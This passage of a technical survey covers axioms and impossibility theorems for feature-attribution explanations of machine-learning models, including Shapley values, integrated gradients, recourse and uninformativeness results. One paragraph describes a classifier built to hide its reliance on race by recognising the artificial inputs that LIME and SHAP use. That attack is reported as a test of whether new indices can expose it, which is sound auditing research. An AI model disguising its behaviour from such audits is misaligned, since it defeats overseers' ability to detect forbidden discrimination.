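| add job | +10 | |
| add savings | | +40 |
| remove job | −30 | |
| remove savings | | −20 |
| add job | +10 | |
| add savings | | +40 |
| Total | −10 | 60 |

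The attributions add up to 50, and the method satisfies linearity and gives zero to features the model ignores. But it gives a permanent job a negative attribution, although having one never lowers anyone's score. The claim covered only paths along which no feature reverses direction, or averages of them, and no such path could produce a negative attribution here.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding the axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the null-player axiom and this new axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never move a feature back towards the baseline. This large family includes integrated gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method. The result extends, with some conditions, to common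 types of neural network.

They found the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness proofs, and the same axiom closes it. Choosing the straight line from the family still requires another argument. Lerma and Lucas had shown in 2021 that other single paths satisfy all the original axioms, including equal treatment of interchangeable features, though none is as simple. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later gave more sets of axioms that characterize the straight line.

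### Giving up completeness

Economists dropped one of Arrow's conditions in the hope of finding at least one acceptable rule. A method already satisfies all of Shapley's axioms, so dropping an axiom allows additional methods, and the user needs a reason to choose among them.

The usual alternatives that give up completeness are semivalues, which Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber described in 1981. A semivalue averages what a feature adds to each group of other features, with weights that depend only on the group's size. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, gives every group the same weight. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature changes the output for one of the four groups that the other two can form, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. The three Banzhaf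 values add up to 3/4, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1.

Kwon and Zou (2022) argue in *WeightedSHAP* that completeness matters little to someone who only wants to know which features are most important, since doubling every attribution leaves their order unchanged. They also argue that weighting all group sizes equally can produce the wrong order. In one of their settings, the output is 1.5 times the first feature plus the second, and the features have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. An input in this setting might have values of 1 and −2.

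| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output if only this feature is known | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Distance from the actual output, −0.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Shapley value | 2.7 | −3.2 |

The first feature alone predicts the output better than the second does, but the second has the larger Shapley value. Kwon and Zou count this as a mistake, and it is if the user wants the fewest features that reproduce the output. A user who wants to know which feature influenced the output more could reasonably prefer the Shapley ranking.

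WeightedSHAP chooses the weights to suit a measure of quality that the user supplies. For their main measure, Kwon and Zou reveal an input's features from the most to the least important, predict the output after each step, and add up the errors. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, the total error was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP and 1.65 for the Shapley value. WeightedSHAP could not have done worse, because they chose its weights to minimise this error and the Shapley weights were among the candidates. Their tests on a different measure, the accuracy of predictions from the top-ranked features, are better evidence. On fraud data, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features were enough to reach a score of 0.995 out of 1 for telling the two classes apart, which the Shapley ranking never reached.

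Users can lose linearity as well as completeness. A semivalue with fixed weights is linear, but WeightedSHAP may choose different weights for different models, and then the attributions for two models need not add up to those for their sum. Kwon and Zou also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure the quality of an attribution. In a related field, the players are pieces of training data and the shares represent what each piece is worth. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) criticizes the freedom of choice that semivalues allow there.

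*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values are convenient to compute for models built from decision trees and often rank features much as Shapley values do. If the rankings agree, someone who needs only a ranking loses little by giving up completeness, but an insurer who turns attributions into premiums would still need it. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) relaxes completeness so that the scores may add up to some other stated total.

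### Giving up symmetry

Frye and colleagues kept completeness and dropped symmetry. If each of two features completely determines the other, they carry the same information, and the Shapley value divides the credit between them equally. Someone who knows which feature causes the other may want to give the cause all the credit. An asymmetric Shapley value still averages over the orders in which features arrive, but the user can give some orders more weight than others or exclude some entirely.

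"Asymmetric Shapley Values" tests the method on census data, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the orderings of features, age, sex, native country and race had to come before features they can influence, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. The network was right 85% of the time, but 76% of people were in the larger income group, so no single feature could account for much.

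The increase occurs because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so it now gets the credit for their effect on the predictions. The increase shows that predictions differ between men and women, which an overseer may want to know even if the model doesn't take sex as an input. It doesn't show that the network uses the sex column. Frye and colleagues calculate v(S) by averaging over similar cases, so even a network that ignored the column could get such an explanation.

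In the reverse order, with effects before causes, sex gets credit only for what marital status, occupation and the other features leave unexplained. Frye and colleagues use a version of this order to test for unfair discrimination when some routes of influence, such as a person's choice of occupation, are considered acceptable. Under Shapley's symmetry axiom, the user doesn't have to choose an order. The asymmetric version requires some knowledge of causes, but partial knowledge is enough because the user can give equal weight to all the orders consistent with that knowledge.

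Frye and colleagues state that these weighted averages are the only methods that satisfy the three remaining axioms. The path that doubled back is a counterexample, because its attributions of −10 for the job and 60 for the other feature satisfy all three. The job adds 10 points in one order and 30 in the other, so no weighted average can give it a negative attribution. Without symmetry, the theorem needs a further axiom like the one that Lundstrom and colleagues added.

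### Questioning linearity and starting again

Some recent work deliberately gives up linearity. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that semivalues often do better than the Shapley value in practical tests, then turns to nonlinear methods. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the least core, an older idea from game theory. The least core keeps completeness but, instead of averaging, chooses shares that minimize the largest shortfall between what any group receives and what it could earn alone.

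Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, regard completeness and the null-player axiom as troublesome. They proved that any method satisfying these two axioms, linearity and a continuity condition must give nearly the same answer on a nearly linear model, which is the slope for each feature times the feature's distance from the baseline. Their theorem allows methods to differ widely on a strongly curved model, so the axioms constrain explanations least for the models that are hardest to understand. Bilodeau and colleagues' uninformativeness result also uses two of these axioms, completeness and linearity.

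Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They first choose attributions for simple models that output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of these simple models, so linearity extends the choice to that model. One natural choice gives each feature the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. This is an established method called a partial dependence plot. Other choices of attribution lead to other existing methods. The user still has to decide what counts as a good explanation, but can do so for a model simple enough to understand completely.

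## 2019 to 2024: lists of explanation axioms that no method can satisfy

The axioms behind SHAP and integrated gradients are consistent, since methods exist that satisfy them. But people often want to learn things from an explanation that those axioms don't guarantee, such as how the output responds to small changes, what they should do to get a different decision, or whether the explanation would still hold if one detail were missing. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups of researchers stated such demands as axioms and found lists that no method can satisfy in full.

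### One number per feature is too few

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. They divide the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the intercept. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) wanted attributions to depend only on the region's weights and intercept, so that two inputs in the same region get the same attributions. They called this property weak dependence on the input. The weights have this property because they are constant within a region.

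Integrated gradients lacks this property. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The baseline is (0, 0), so the straight line from it to each input below passes through both regions, and the attributions combine the gradients from both.

| Input | Output | Credit from the lower region | Credit from the upper region | Attributions |
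|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 1 and 3 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 1 and 3 | 9 and 3 | 10 and 6 |

All three inputs follow the rule 3x₁ + x₂, so changing the first feature affects the output three times as much as the same change in the second. Yet the second feature's attribution is larger at (1.5, 1.5), the two are equal at (2, 2), and the first feature's is larger at (4, 4).

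Completeness in its usual sense conflicts with weak dependence, because the attributions would have to add up to 6 at one input and 16 at another, so they could not be the same at both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore weakened completeness to require only that some formula gives the output from the attributions and the input. If the method uses a baseline, the formula may also use the attributions at the baseline, and it needs to give only the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. The slopes 3 and 1 meet this requirement at (4, 4), because 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16.

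Even this weaker form of completeness conflicts with weak dependence. Suppose two banks each give every applicant 10 points, plus 2 points for each thousand euros of income above a threshold.

| Threshold | Score at income 0 | Slope at 0 | Score at income 50 | Slope at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 2 |

The slopes are identical, but an applicant with an income of 50 is 40 points above the baseline at one bank and 60 at the other, and nobody could work out which from the slopes. A different method might distinguish these two models but would fail on others. With n features, the rule for a region consists of n + 1 numbers (n slopes and an intercept), but there are only n attributions, so some different rules must share the same attributions. This step requires the attributions to change continuously with the model, an assumption Srinivas and Fleuret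 do not state. Without it, a method could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits.

The conflict does not arise if the model has no intercepts, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, because the intercept then cancels out. The example with the rules x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ illustrates a quirk of integrated gradients rather than the theorem, since neither rule has an intercept. Taimeskhanov and Garreau found a related contradiction when they tried to state completeness without a baseline.

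Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is a larger explanation. The intercepts come from the network's biases, which are constants that it adds at each neuron, so they gave every bias a score as well. In a network whose neurons replace negative values with zero, the output is then exactly:

F(x) = Σ (slope for feature i) × xᵢ + Σ (slope for bias j) × bⱼ

Without biases, doubling every feature would double the output, and the first sum alone would equal F(x). The formula covers biases by treating each one as an extra input. At the bank with a threshold of 30, the biases are −30 and 10. An applicant with an income of 50 gets 2 × 50 = 100 for income, 2 × (−30) = −60 for the threshold and 10 for the constant, for a total of 50. For an income of 60, the income score rises to 120, but the slope and the two bias scores stay the same. The slope and the bias scores together satisfy both axioms, and Srinivas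 and Fleuret call them full gradients.

Economists avoided Arrow's impossibility result by letting voters report more than a ranking. Here the extra information would go in the explanation. Adding just one number for each input, the local intercept (−50 in the example), would remove the contradiction, so the conflict comes from the format of the explanation. Scoring every bias separately would violate the axioms for integrated gradients, because two networks with identical outputs can divide the same intercept differently among their biases and so get different explanations.

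A list of scores for every bias in an image network is also unreadable. Srinivas and Fleuret combined the scores into a single picture, FullGrad, with one number per pixel, and acknowledged that it cannot satisfy both axioms. They tested this picture by blacking out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, and FullGrad's choices changed the network's output least. But the best way of combining the scores depended on the test. A version that kept the plus and minus signs worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

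### Advice that has to reverse

A person whom a system has rejected wants to know which realistic change would get her accepted. Researchers call such an option recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, read attributions as a direction in which to change the features. They call a method recourse sensitive if that direction always leads to a good enough result within the person's reach. If x is her input and at least one good enough input y lies within a distance δ, the attributions must satisfy

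φ(x) = α(y − x) for some such y and some α > 0.

If no such y exists, the attributions can be anything. Fokkema and colleagues also wanted attributions to be continuous, so that they never jump when the input changes slightly, and similar people get similar advice. They proved that for some continuous models, no method has both properties. Under mild conditions, this is true for any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs.

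Fokkema and colleagues base one example on van Erven's struggle to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In their version, an automatic check accepts a portrait if the person stands out enough from the background. Let d be the person's average brightness minus the background's. The score is d². With the threshold they fitted to 53 pictures, the check accepts a portrait if d is at least about 77 or at most about −77.

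Suppose the user can change d by up to 100. At d = −50 she can reach −77 but not 77, so the attribution must be negative, meaning that she should make the person darker relative to the background. At d = 50 it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. But a zero attribution means she should change nothing, and she could fix any of the pictures in between, so recourse sensitivity rules out zero there.

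The conflict depends on how much the user can change:

| Largest change in d | Raising d works from | Lowering d works from | Can the advice be continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17 upwards | −17 downwards | yes, it can pass through zero where no change would help |
| 100 | −23 upwards | 23 downwards | no |
| 160 | any rejected picture | any rejected picture | yes, it can always be to raise d |

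Fokkema and colleagues worked out exactly when both properties are possible for a single feature. Everyone who can succeed must get a direction that works, and there must be a gap between the people who should increase the feature and those who should decrease it. The gap can contain people who need no change or for whom no change would work. They proved a similar result for people who can change only one of several features at a time.

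If people can change several features at once, both properties are possible when the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that any input on the straight line between two accepted ones is also accepted. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves smoothly as the person's own input changes. For example, the set is convex when a bank accepts everyone above a certain score on a linear model. Requiring convexity restricts the domain, as Black's single-peaked preferences do, and the authors consider this too strict for most models in use. Adding a squared feature to a linear model can make the set non-convex.

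Existing methods fail in different ways. For a picture with almost no contrast, integrated gradients gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value. None of these results helps the user, because changing every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged. A counterfactual explanation, which shows the nearest accepted input, always provides recourse, but a small change in the input can reverse its advice, from raising d by 76 at d = 1 to lowering it by 76 at d = −1.

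Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up continuity, since a person who asks for recourse has little use for smooth advice that doesn't work. They add that the jumps still matter. Inputs with more than one nearest accepted input are rare, but many people may be close to one, and each of them has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. A more promising remedy is to return every direction that works. As d rises from −50 to 50, the user would see one option, then both, then only the other, so a small change could add or remove an option but would never replace it with its opposite.

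The proof is topological because it depends on continuity, but the difficulty arises because similar users sometimes need different advice, whatever the formula. In a digital picture, brightness takes only whole values, so d moves in small steps and any method counts as continuous. A method could still give one picture −0.001 and the next +0.001. The numbers would be close together, but the advice would be opposite. Caraker and colleagues, by contrast, point out that their impossibility result for feature rankings holds even for a finite set of models, where continuity imposes no constraint.

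Fokkema and colleagues' definition of recourse sensitivity also has a gap, because it allows any attribution for people who cannot change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested explanations by SHAP and LIME, which lenders use widely. In one test, 22.2% of the people the model denied could do nothing to change its prediction. An explanation that highlighted any feature would have misled them, but the definition would still allow it.

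### One simple explanation for many versions of a case

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient. The system explains the dose by giving weights of 1, 1 and 2 to three positive test signals, A, B and C. The doctor asks what it would recommend without C. The weights for A and B add up to 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. Each set of weights adds up to the recommended dose, but the first set could not be used to predict the second.

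Zhang and colleagues studied methods that work by removing features from an input, as SHAP and LIME do. An input with n features has 2ⁿ versions, because each feature can be present or absent. An explanation is a function g that predicts the model's output for these versions. They considered three properties:

- Interpretability: g belongs to some chosen class of simple functions, such as weighted sums.
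- Exactness: g gives the model's exact output for the version that it explains.
- Uniformity: the method gives the same g for every version.

They call exactness "efficiency" and uniformity "consistency", and name their result the Impossible Trinity. They prove it by showing that if g is the same for every version and exact for each, then g is the model itself. So if the model is not in the class of simple functions, neither is g.

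This is the least surprising of the impossibility results because it follows almost directly from the definitions. Any summary simpler than the original must leave something out. Most of the paper is about the more useful question of how much it leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues kept uniformity and relaxed exactness to a property they call truthfulness. They write the model as a sum of terms, one for each feature, each pair of features, each group of three and so on, and choose which terms people can read. An explanation is truthful if it gets all the readable terms right. A truthful explanation has the smallest average squared error, over all versions, of any explanation that uses only those terms. For example, in the bank's model that scores applicants on a permanent job and savings, the readable terms could be just those for single features.

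| Version | Model | Shapley values | Truthful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| job only | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| savings only | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| both | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Both explanations give 20 points for the job and 30 for savings, but the truthful one starts from −5 instead of 0. It is wrong by 5 points for every version, so the name "truthful" overstates its accuracy. The Shapley values are exact for two versions and wrong by 10 for the others. A doctor who wants to know what would happen without C may still prefer small errors everywhere to exactness in one case. When only single features are readable, the truthful weights are the Banzhaf values.

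To estimate truthful explanations, Zhang and colleagues used the existing algorithm Harmonica, which fits the readable terms to a random sample of versions. They included terms for pairs of features and, in some tests, for groups of three. They also tried relaxing uniformity slightly by dividing the versions among several explanations. With such a division, the explanations' total error plus their total disagreement with their own average is at least the error of the best single explanation.

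The largest improvement reported for Harmonica, an error 31.8 times lower than that of integrated gradients, comes from a variant that could use nine different explanations. The test used 1,000 photographs, each divided into 16 regions, with at most one region hidden, which gives only 17 versions of each photograph. Integrated gradients had a single weight for each region, whereas the variant also had terms for groups of regions. The variant was also fitted by minimising the same kind of error that the test measures. The result therefore shows how much accuracy a more complex and less uniform explanation can gain, but not that Harmonica is better when the explanation must be equally simple.

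Another of their tests measured the error in the terms for up to three regions. The version of Harmonica with terms for three regions did best on the photographs, with an error of 0.246. The version limited to pairs had an error of 0.660, worse than two rival methods also limited to pairs, which had errors of 0.430 and 0.474.

### Sharing a fixed total among reasons

Some explanations list features instead of giving each one a weight. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A decision can have many abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that refuses a property loan to a 22-year-old with a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000. The refusal has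 three abductive explanations: age and credit score; age and balance; and balance, credit score and purpose.

One reason alone would hide the others, and a complete list may be too long to read. Biradar and colleagues therefore looked for rules that turn the list into one score per feature. They adapted Shapley's axioms to this task:

- Symmetry: changing the order of the features does not change their scores.
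- Null feature: a feature that appears in no reason gets 0.
- Minimal monotonicity: if all the reasons that contain a feature in one case are also reasons in another, its score in the second case is at least as high.
- Fixed total: the scores add up to 1.

No rule satisfies all four axioms. Suppose features 1 and 2 form the only reason for a decision. By symmetry and the fixed total, each gets 1/2. Now suppose another decision has two reasons, one formed by features 1 and 2 and the other by features 3 and 4. Features 1 and 2 appear in the same reasons as before, so by minimal monotonicity each must still get 1/2. The same argument gives features 3 and 4 scores of 1/2 each, so the total is 2 instead of the required 1.

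Minimal monotonicity acts here much as independence does in Arrow's theorem. It prevents reasons that do not contain a feature from affecting that feature's score, while a fixed total means that one score can rise only if another falls. Dividing the scores by their sum would restore the total of 1, but each new reason that does not contain feature 1 would then lower feature 1's score.

The conflict is arithmetic, and Biradar and colleagues removed it by letting the total grow with the number of reasons. They borrowed two indices from the study of voting power. The Holler–Packel index counts the reasons that contain a feature. The Deegan–Packel index gives each reason one point and divides it equally among the reason's features. They also proposed a Responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

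| Index | Purpose | Age | Balance | Credit score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3 |
| Responsibility | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/6 |

If the total must equal the number of reasons, the Deegan–Packel index is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. The proof reuses the step that caused the contradiction. For a feature that is missing from some reasons, minimal monotonicity reduces the problem to a case with fewer reasons. Features that appear in every reason are interchangeable, so they share the rest of the total equally. If the total must instead equal the combined size of all the reasons, the same argument shows that the Holler–Packel index is the only rule. The Responsibility index is the only rule that satisfies a different list of axioms. Changing one number in one axiom turns an impossibility result into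 a characterisation, but the user still has to choose the number. Biradar and colleagues do not recommend one index over the others.

They also tested whether the indices could expose a model built to hide its use of race. The model used only race to predict the risk of reoffending for realistic defendants, but switched to two irrelevant features for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. Race never appeared among LIME's top three features in the attack on LIME, while SHAP ranked it first for 41.6% of the defendants in the attack on SHAP. The new indices ranked race first for at least 84.5% in both attacks, and most of the exceptions were people whose data the model had misclassified as artificial inputs. The Responsibility index often produced ties, though, and in the attack on LIME it ranked each irrelevant feature first for about 60% of defendants.

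An overseer looking for a forbidden feature would value this result. The improvement probably comes less from the axioms than from the abductive explanations, which take every possible input into account. For most common types of model, finding even one such explanation can take an impractically long time.

### Which axioms fit together

To avoid that cost, a method can check its reasons against a sample of cases instead of every possible input. Amgoud and colleagues studied such methods, and four of their axioms led to the contradiction among the four loan applicants. They went on to map the whole list of ten. Two basic axioms always apply: a reason must be true of the person and must fit the sample. Among the sets that include both, exactly five are incompatible and have no smaller incompatible set inside them, and exactly five are compatible and cannot take another axiom. The compatible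 sets correspond to a few types of method:

| Method | What it guarantees | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| list every reason that fits the sample | everyone gets a reason, and no valid reason is missing | reasons for opposite decisions can fit the same person |
| list only the reasons with nothing superfluous | everyone gets a reason without unnecessary facts | reasons for opposite decisions can fit the same person |
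| check reasons against every possible input | everyone gets a reason, and no two conflict | the search is too slow for most models |
| give no reasons at all | nothing conflicts and nothing is superfluous | nobody learns anything |

The third row covers two of the five sets, since a method that checks every input can list either all the reasons or only those with nothing superfluous. These reasons never conflict, because no possible applicant can fit both a reason that guarantees approval and one that guarantees refusal. The contradiction among the loan applicants therefore comes from missing information about the model. More information would remove it, but the computation would take much longer.

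Other incompatible sets concern what happens when the sample grows. Suppose the sample contains a low earner with a past default, whom the bank refused, and a low earner with a clean history, whom it approved. The only reason for the refusal with nothing superfluous is "past default". If the sample then gains a high earner with a past default whom the bank approved, "past default" no longer fits the data, and the reason becomes "low income and past default". One axiom requires that no reason be withdrawn as the sample grows, and another requires that none be added. Losing either should matter little to an overseer, because an explanation based on limited evidence should change when the evidence does.

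*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves similar results for explanations that describe how an input would have to differ to get another decision. It identifies sets of axioms that no method can satisfy together and shows that each combination not ruled out by the proofs has at least one method that satisfies it.

Amgoud and colleagues would allow superfluous facts in reasons drawn from a sample. They argue that conflicting reasons are errors and that laws granting a right to an explanation imply that everyone must get a reason. They illustrate the trade-off with a set of 101 zoo animals, described by 16 features. The shortest reason for classifying an antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and the shortest reason for classifying a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. An imaginary animal that had feathers and gave milk would fit both reasons. One method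 avoids all such conflicts by using only reasons that no other valid reason could contradict. For the antelope, it produced a reason with 14 of the 16 features, none of which could be removed.

Their other solution is to train a decision tree that classifies all 101 animals correctly and to explain the tree. The antelope is then a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers and does not give milk. These reasons are short and cannot conflict. But the tree may disagree with the original classifier about animals outside the sample, so an overseer who relies on these reasons could be wrong about how the classifier treats those animals.

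## 2022 to 2025: complete and linear attributions that may tell the user nothing

A complete and linear method gives the user a number for every feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, examines what a user can conclude about the model from those numbers.

### The test

Suppose an applicant who earns 50 thousand euros wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. To keep the example small, suppose also that the score either rises steadily between incomes of 40 and 60 or falls steadily. Someone who sees only the attributions must decide which. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, which is a rule that turns the attributions into an answer. The rule may involve chance, so for each list of attributions a it has some probability t(a) of answering "rising". Two numbers measure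 how good it is:

- Sensitivity: the lowest probability of answering "rising" for any model whose score rises.
- Specificity: the lowest probability of answering "falling" for any model whose score falls.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and for any such guesser the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

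specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The same bound applies to other questions about how the model behaves in a fixed neighbourhood of the input, such as whether a feature affects the output there at all.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not limit its behaviour further away. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough to meet this condition, and neural networks can represent them easily. Linear models are too simple, because their slope is the same everywhere.

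The other assumption is that the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood. If the bank compared the applicant with an otherwise identical person who earns 45, income would get the whole difference between the scores at 50 and 45, which is information about the scores at the incomes she asked about.

### Why rising and falling models look alike

The proof needs only models without interactions, whose output is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). In such a model, the linearity axiom that Bilodeau and colleagues use gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. A single feature has nothing to share the credit with, so completeness fixes the amount:

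aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline)

Integrated gradients follows this formula, and so does SHAP when it replaces absent features independently of the others. The first term depends on the function at only one point, and the second is an average that can include distant points. Neither term contains the slope at xⱼ.

For example, suppose half of the baseline applicants earn 20 and the other half earn 80. Each row below is a different model, whose output changes linearly between the incomes shown.

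| Model | Score at 20 | at 40 | at 50 | at 60 | at 80 | Baseline average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| falling | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| rising | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 | +20 |
| falling | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| rising | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 70 | −20 |
| falling | 120 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 70 | −20 |

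A rising and a falling model can both give income an attribution of zero, and changing the scores at 20 and 80 can produce any other attribution without affecting the scores between 40 and 60. The applicant's own score is 50 in every row, so knowing it does not help. A model that gives 50 points to anyone earning between 20 and 60, and 10 points to anyone earning 80, also gives income an attribution of +20, although small changes in her income would not change her score.

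The bound follows from any such pair. Suppose both models have the attributions a, and the rule answers "rising" 70% of the time when it receives a, so t(a) = 0.7. The rule is then right about the rising model 70% of the time and about the falling one 30% of the time, so its sensitivity is at most 0.7 and its specificity is at most 0.3. In general, the two limits are t(a) and 1 − t(a), which add up to 1. With more features, the same adjustment can be made to each feature's function separately, until the two models have identical attributions for every feature.

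### No contradiction between the axioms

The attributions for the six models in the table are both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to read the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem applies only to methods with both properties, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues themselves prove that SHAP and integrated gradients have them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau summarise the theorem better when they say that, under very general assumptions about the model, a large positive attribution does not justify concluding that a feature is important.

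The misreading matters because it suggests the wrong remedy, which is to give up an axiom. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this one does not require that, and doing it may not help. For example, a method that assigns zero to every feature in every model is linear but not complete, and it is still useless.

### Networks trained on real data

The theorem guarantees only that each rule fails on some pair of models, and a trained network might never resemble either of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to use the attributions to answer questions about recourse and spurious features.

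Bilodeau and colleagues judged the answers with ROC curves. A user might answer "rising" whenever the attribution is above some threshold. A ROC curve plots the share of rising cases caught against the share of falling cases mislabelled, for every threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a useful method produces a curve well above it. They concluded from these experiments that the impossibility also affects neural networks trained on real data. A ROC curve summarises typical performance over the cases tested, whereas the theorem's sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, so the experiments are better evidence about ordinary use, though they cover only these datasets and questions.

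Another of their results is that, for models drawn at random in their setting, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. A simplified version shows why. The incomes between a single baseline and the applicant are divided into two equally long stretches. The slope of the score on each stretch is random, independent of the other, and equally likely to be positive or negative. The attribution is the total change over both stretches, but the applicant needs to know the sign of the slope on the nearer one. The slopes have opposite signs half the time, and in half of those cases the distant stretch is steeper and decides the sign of the total, so the attribution has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. With ten stretches and normally distributed slopes, this rises to about 40%.

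Bilodeau and colleagues obtain a constant of 0.2858, but their proof assumes, without saying so, that the mean of the baseline is zero. The exact figure matters less than how it depends on the model. With two stretches, the sign is right three times out of four, and this advantage over a coin toss shrinks as the model bends more often between the baseline and the input.

### Asking the model directly

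Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients pass the test if it is local enough. A positive slope for income at 50 means that some small increase in income raises the score.

The guarantee for gradients covers only small enough changes in income, and how small depends on the model. Suppose a score equals x − 0.02 sin(100(x − 50)), where x is income in thousands of euros. The score never differs from x by more than 0.02 points, so a raise of one thousand euros adds about one point. But the slope at 50 is −1, so the gradient would suggest that earning more lowers the score. An applicant usually has a particular raise in mind, which may be too large for the guarantee to cover.

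The bank can answer her more simply by entering the higher income and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients once the user states the task. Their comparison includes models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. Knowing this limit would not help someone use the attributions to tell the rising models in the table from the falling ones, because none of the six gains or loses more than three points per thousand euros.

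The limit is very useful for direct queries. If the bank runs the model at each whole-number income from 50 to 60, every income in that range is within 0.5 of a tested one. Its score can differ from the nearest tested score by at most 1.5 points, so eleven runs describe the whole range to that accuracy.

A grid like this becomes impractical when many features can change together. Eleven values for each of ten features make about 26 billion combinations. Random sampling needs fewer evaluations but gives a weaker guarantee. If removing a watermark changes the label of at least 1% of the pictures in a collection, 300 pictures chosen at random will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Integrated gradients can need as many evaluations to explain one picture.

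Direct queries require access to the model, which the bank and its auditors have but a rejected applicant usually does not. The queries must also be precise. If the applicant earns more, her debt falls as a percentage of her income, so the bank must decide whether to change only the income entry or the debt percentage as well. An attribution depends on the same decision, but it is built into the choice of baseline and the treatment of absent features, where few users will notice it.

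A correct explanation can also mislead someone who has a different question in mind. Suppose a warehouse weighs goods in their crates, and a model estimates the weight of the goods by subtracting the weight of the crate. If heavy goods are no more likely than light ones to be in heavy crates, the crate's weight has no statistical association with the weight of the goods. The model still needs the crate's weight, and attribution methods assign it importance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors. This should satisfy someone who wants to know what the model uses, but a doctor looking for signs of a disease could end up studying a feature unrelated to it.

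### What the user already knows about the model

Critics can still object that the theorem is about every model in a rich class, while the user has only one model, and it may be fairly simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to examine this objection by making the user's background knowledge part of the definition.

The user starts with a class of models she considers possible. Learning the prediction for one input rules out some of them, and an explanation of that prediction may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it also narrows down the model's behaviour on other inputs. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, for a random sample of inputs, the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that was previously possible. Even excluding a single pattern in a tiny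 region around the input would be enough.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
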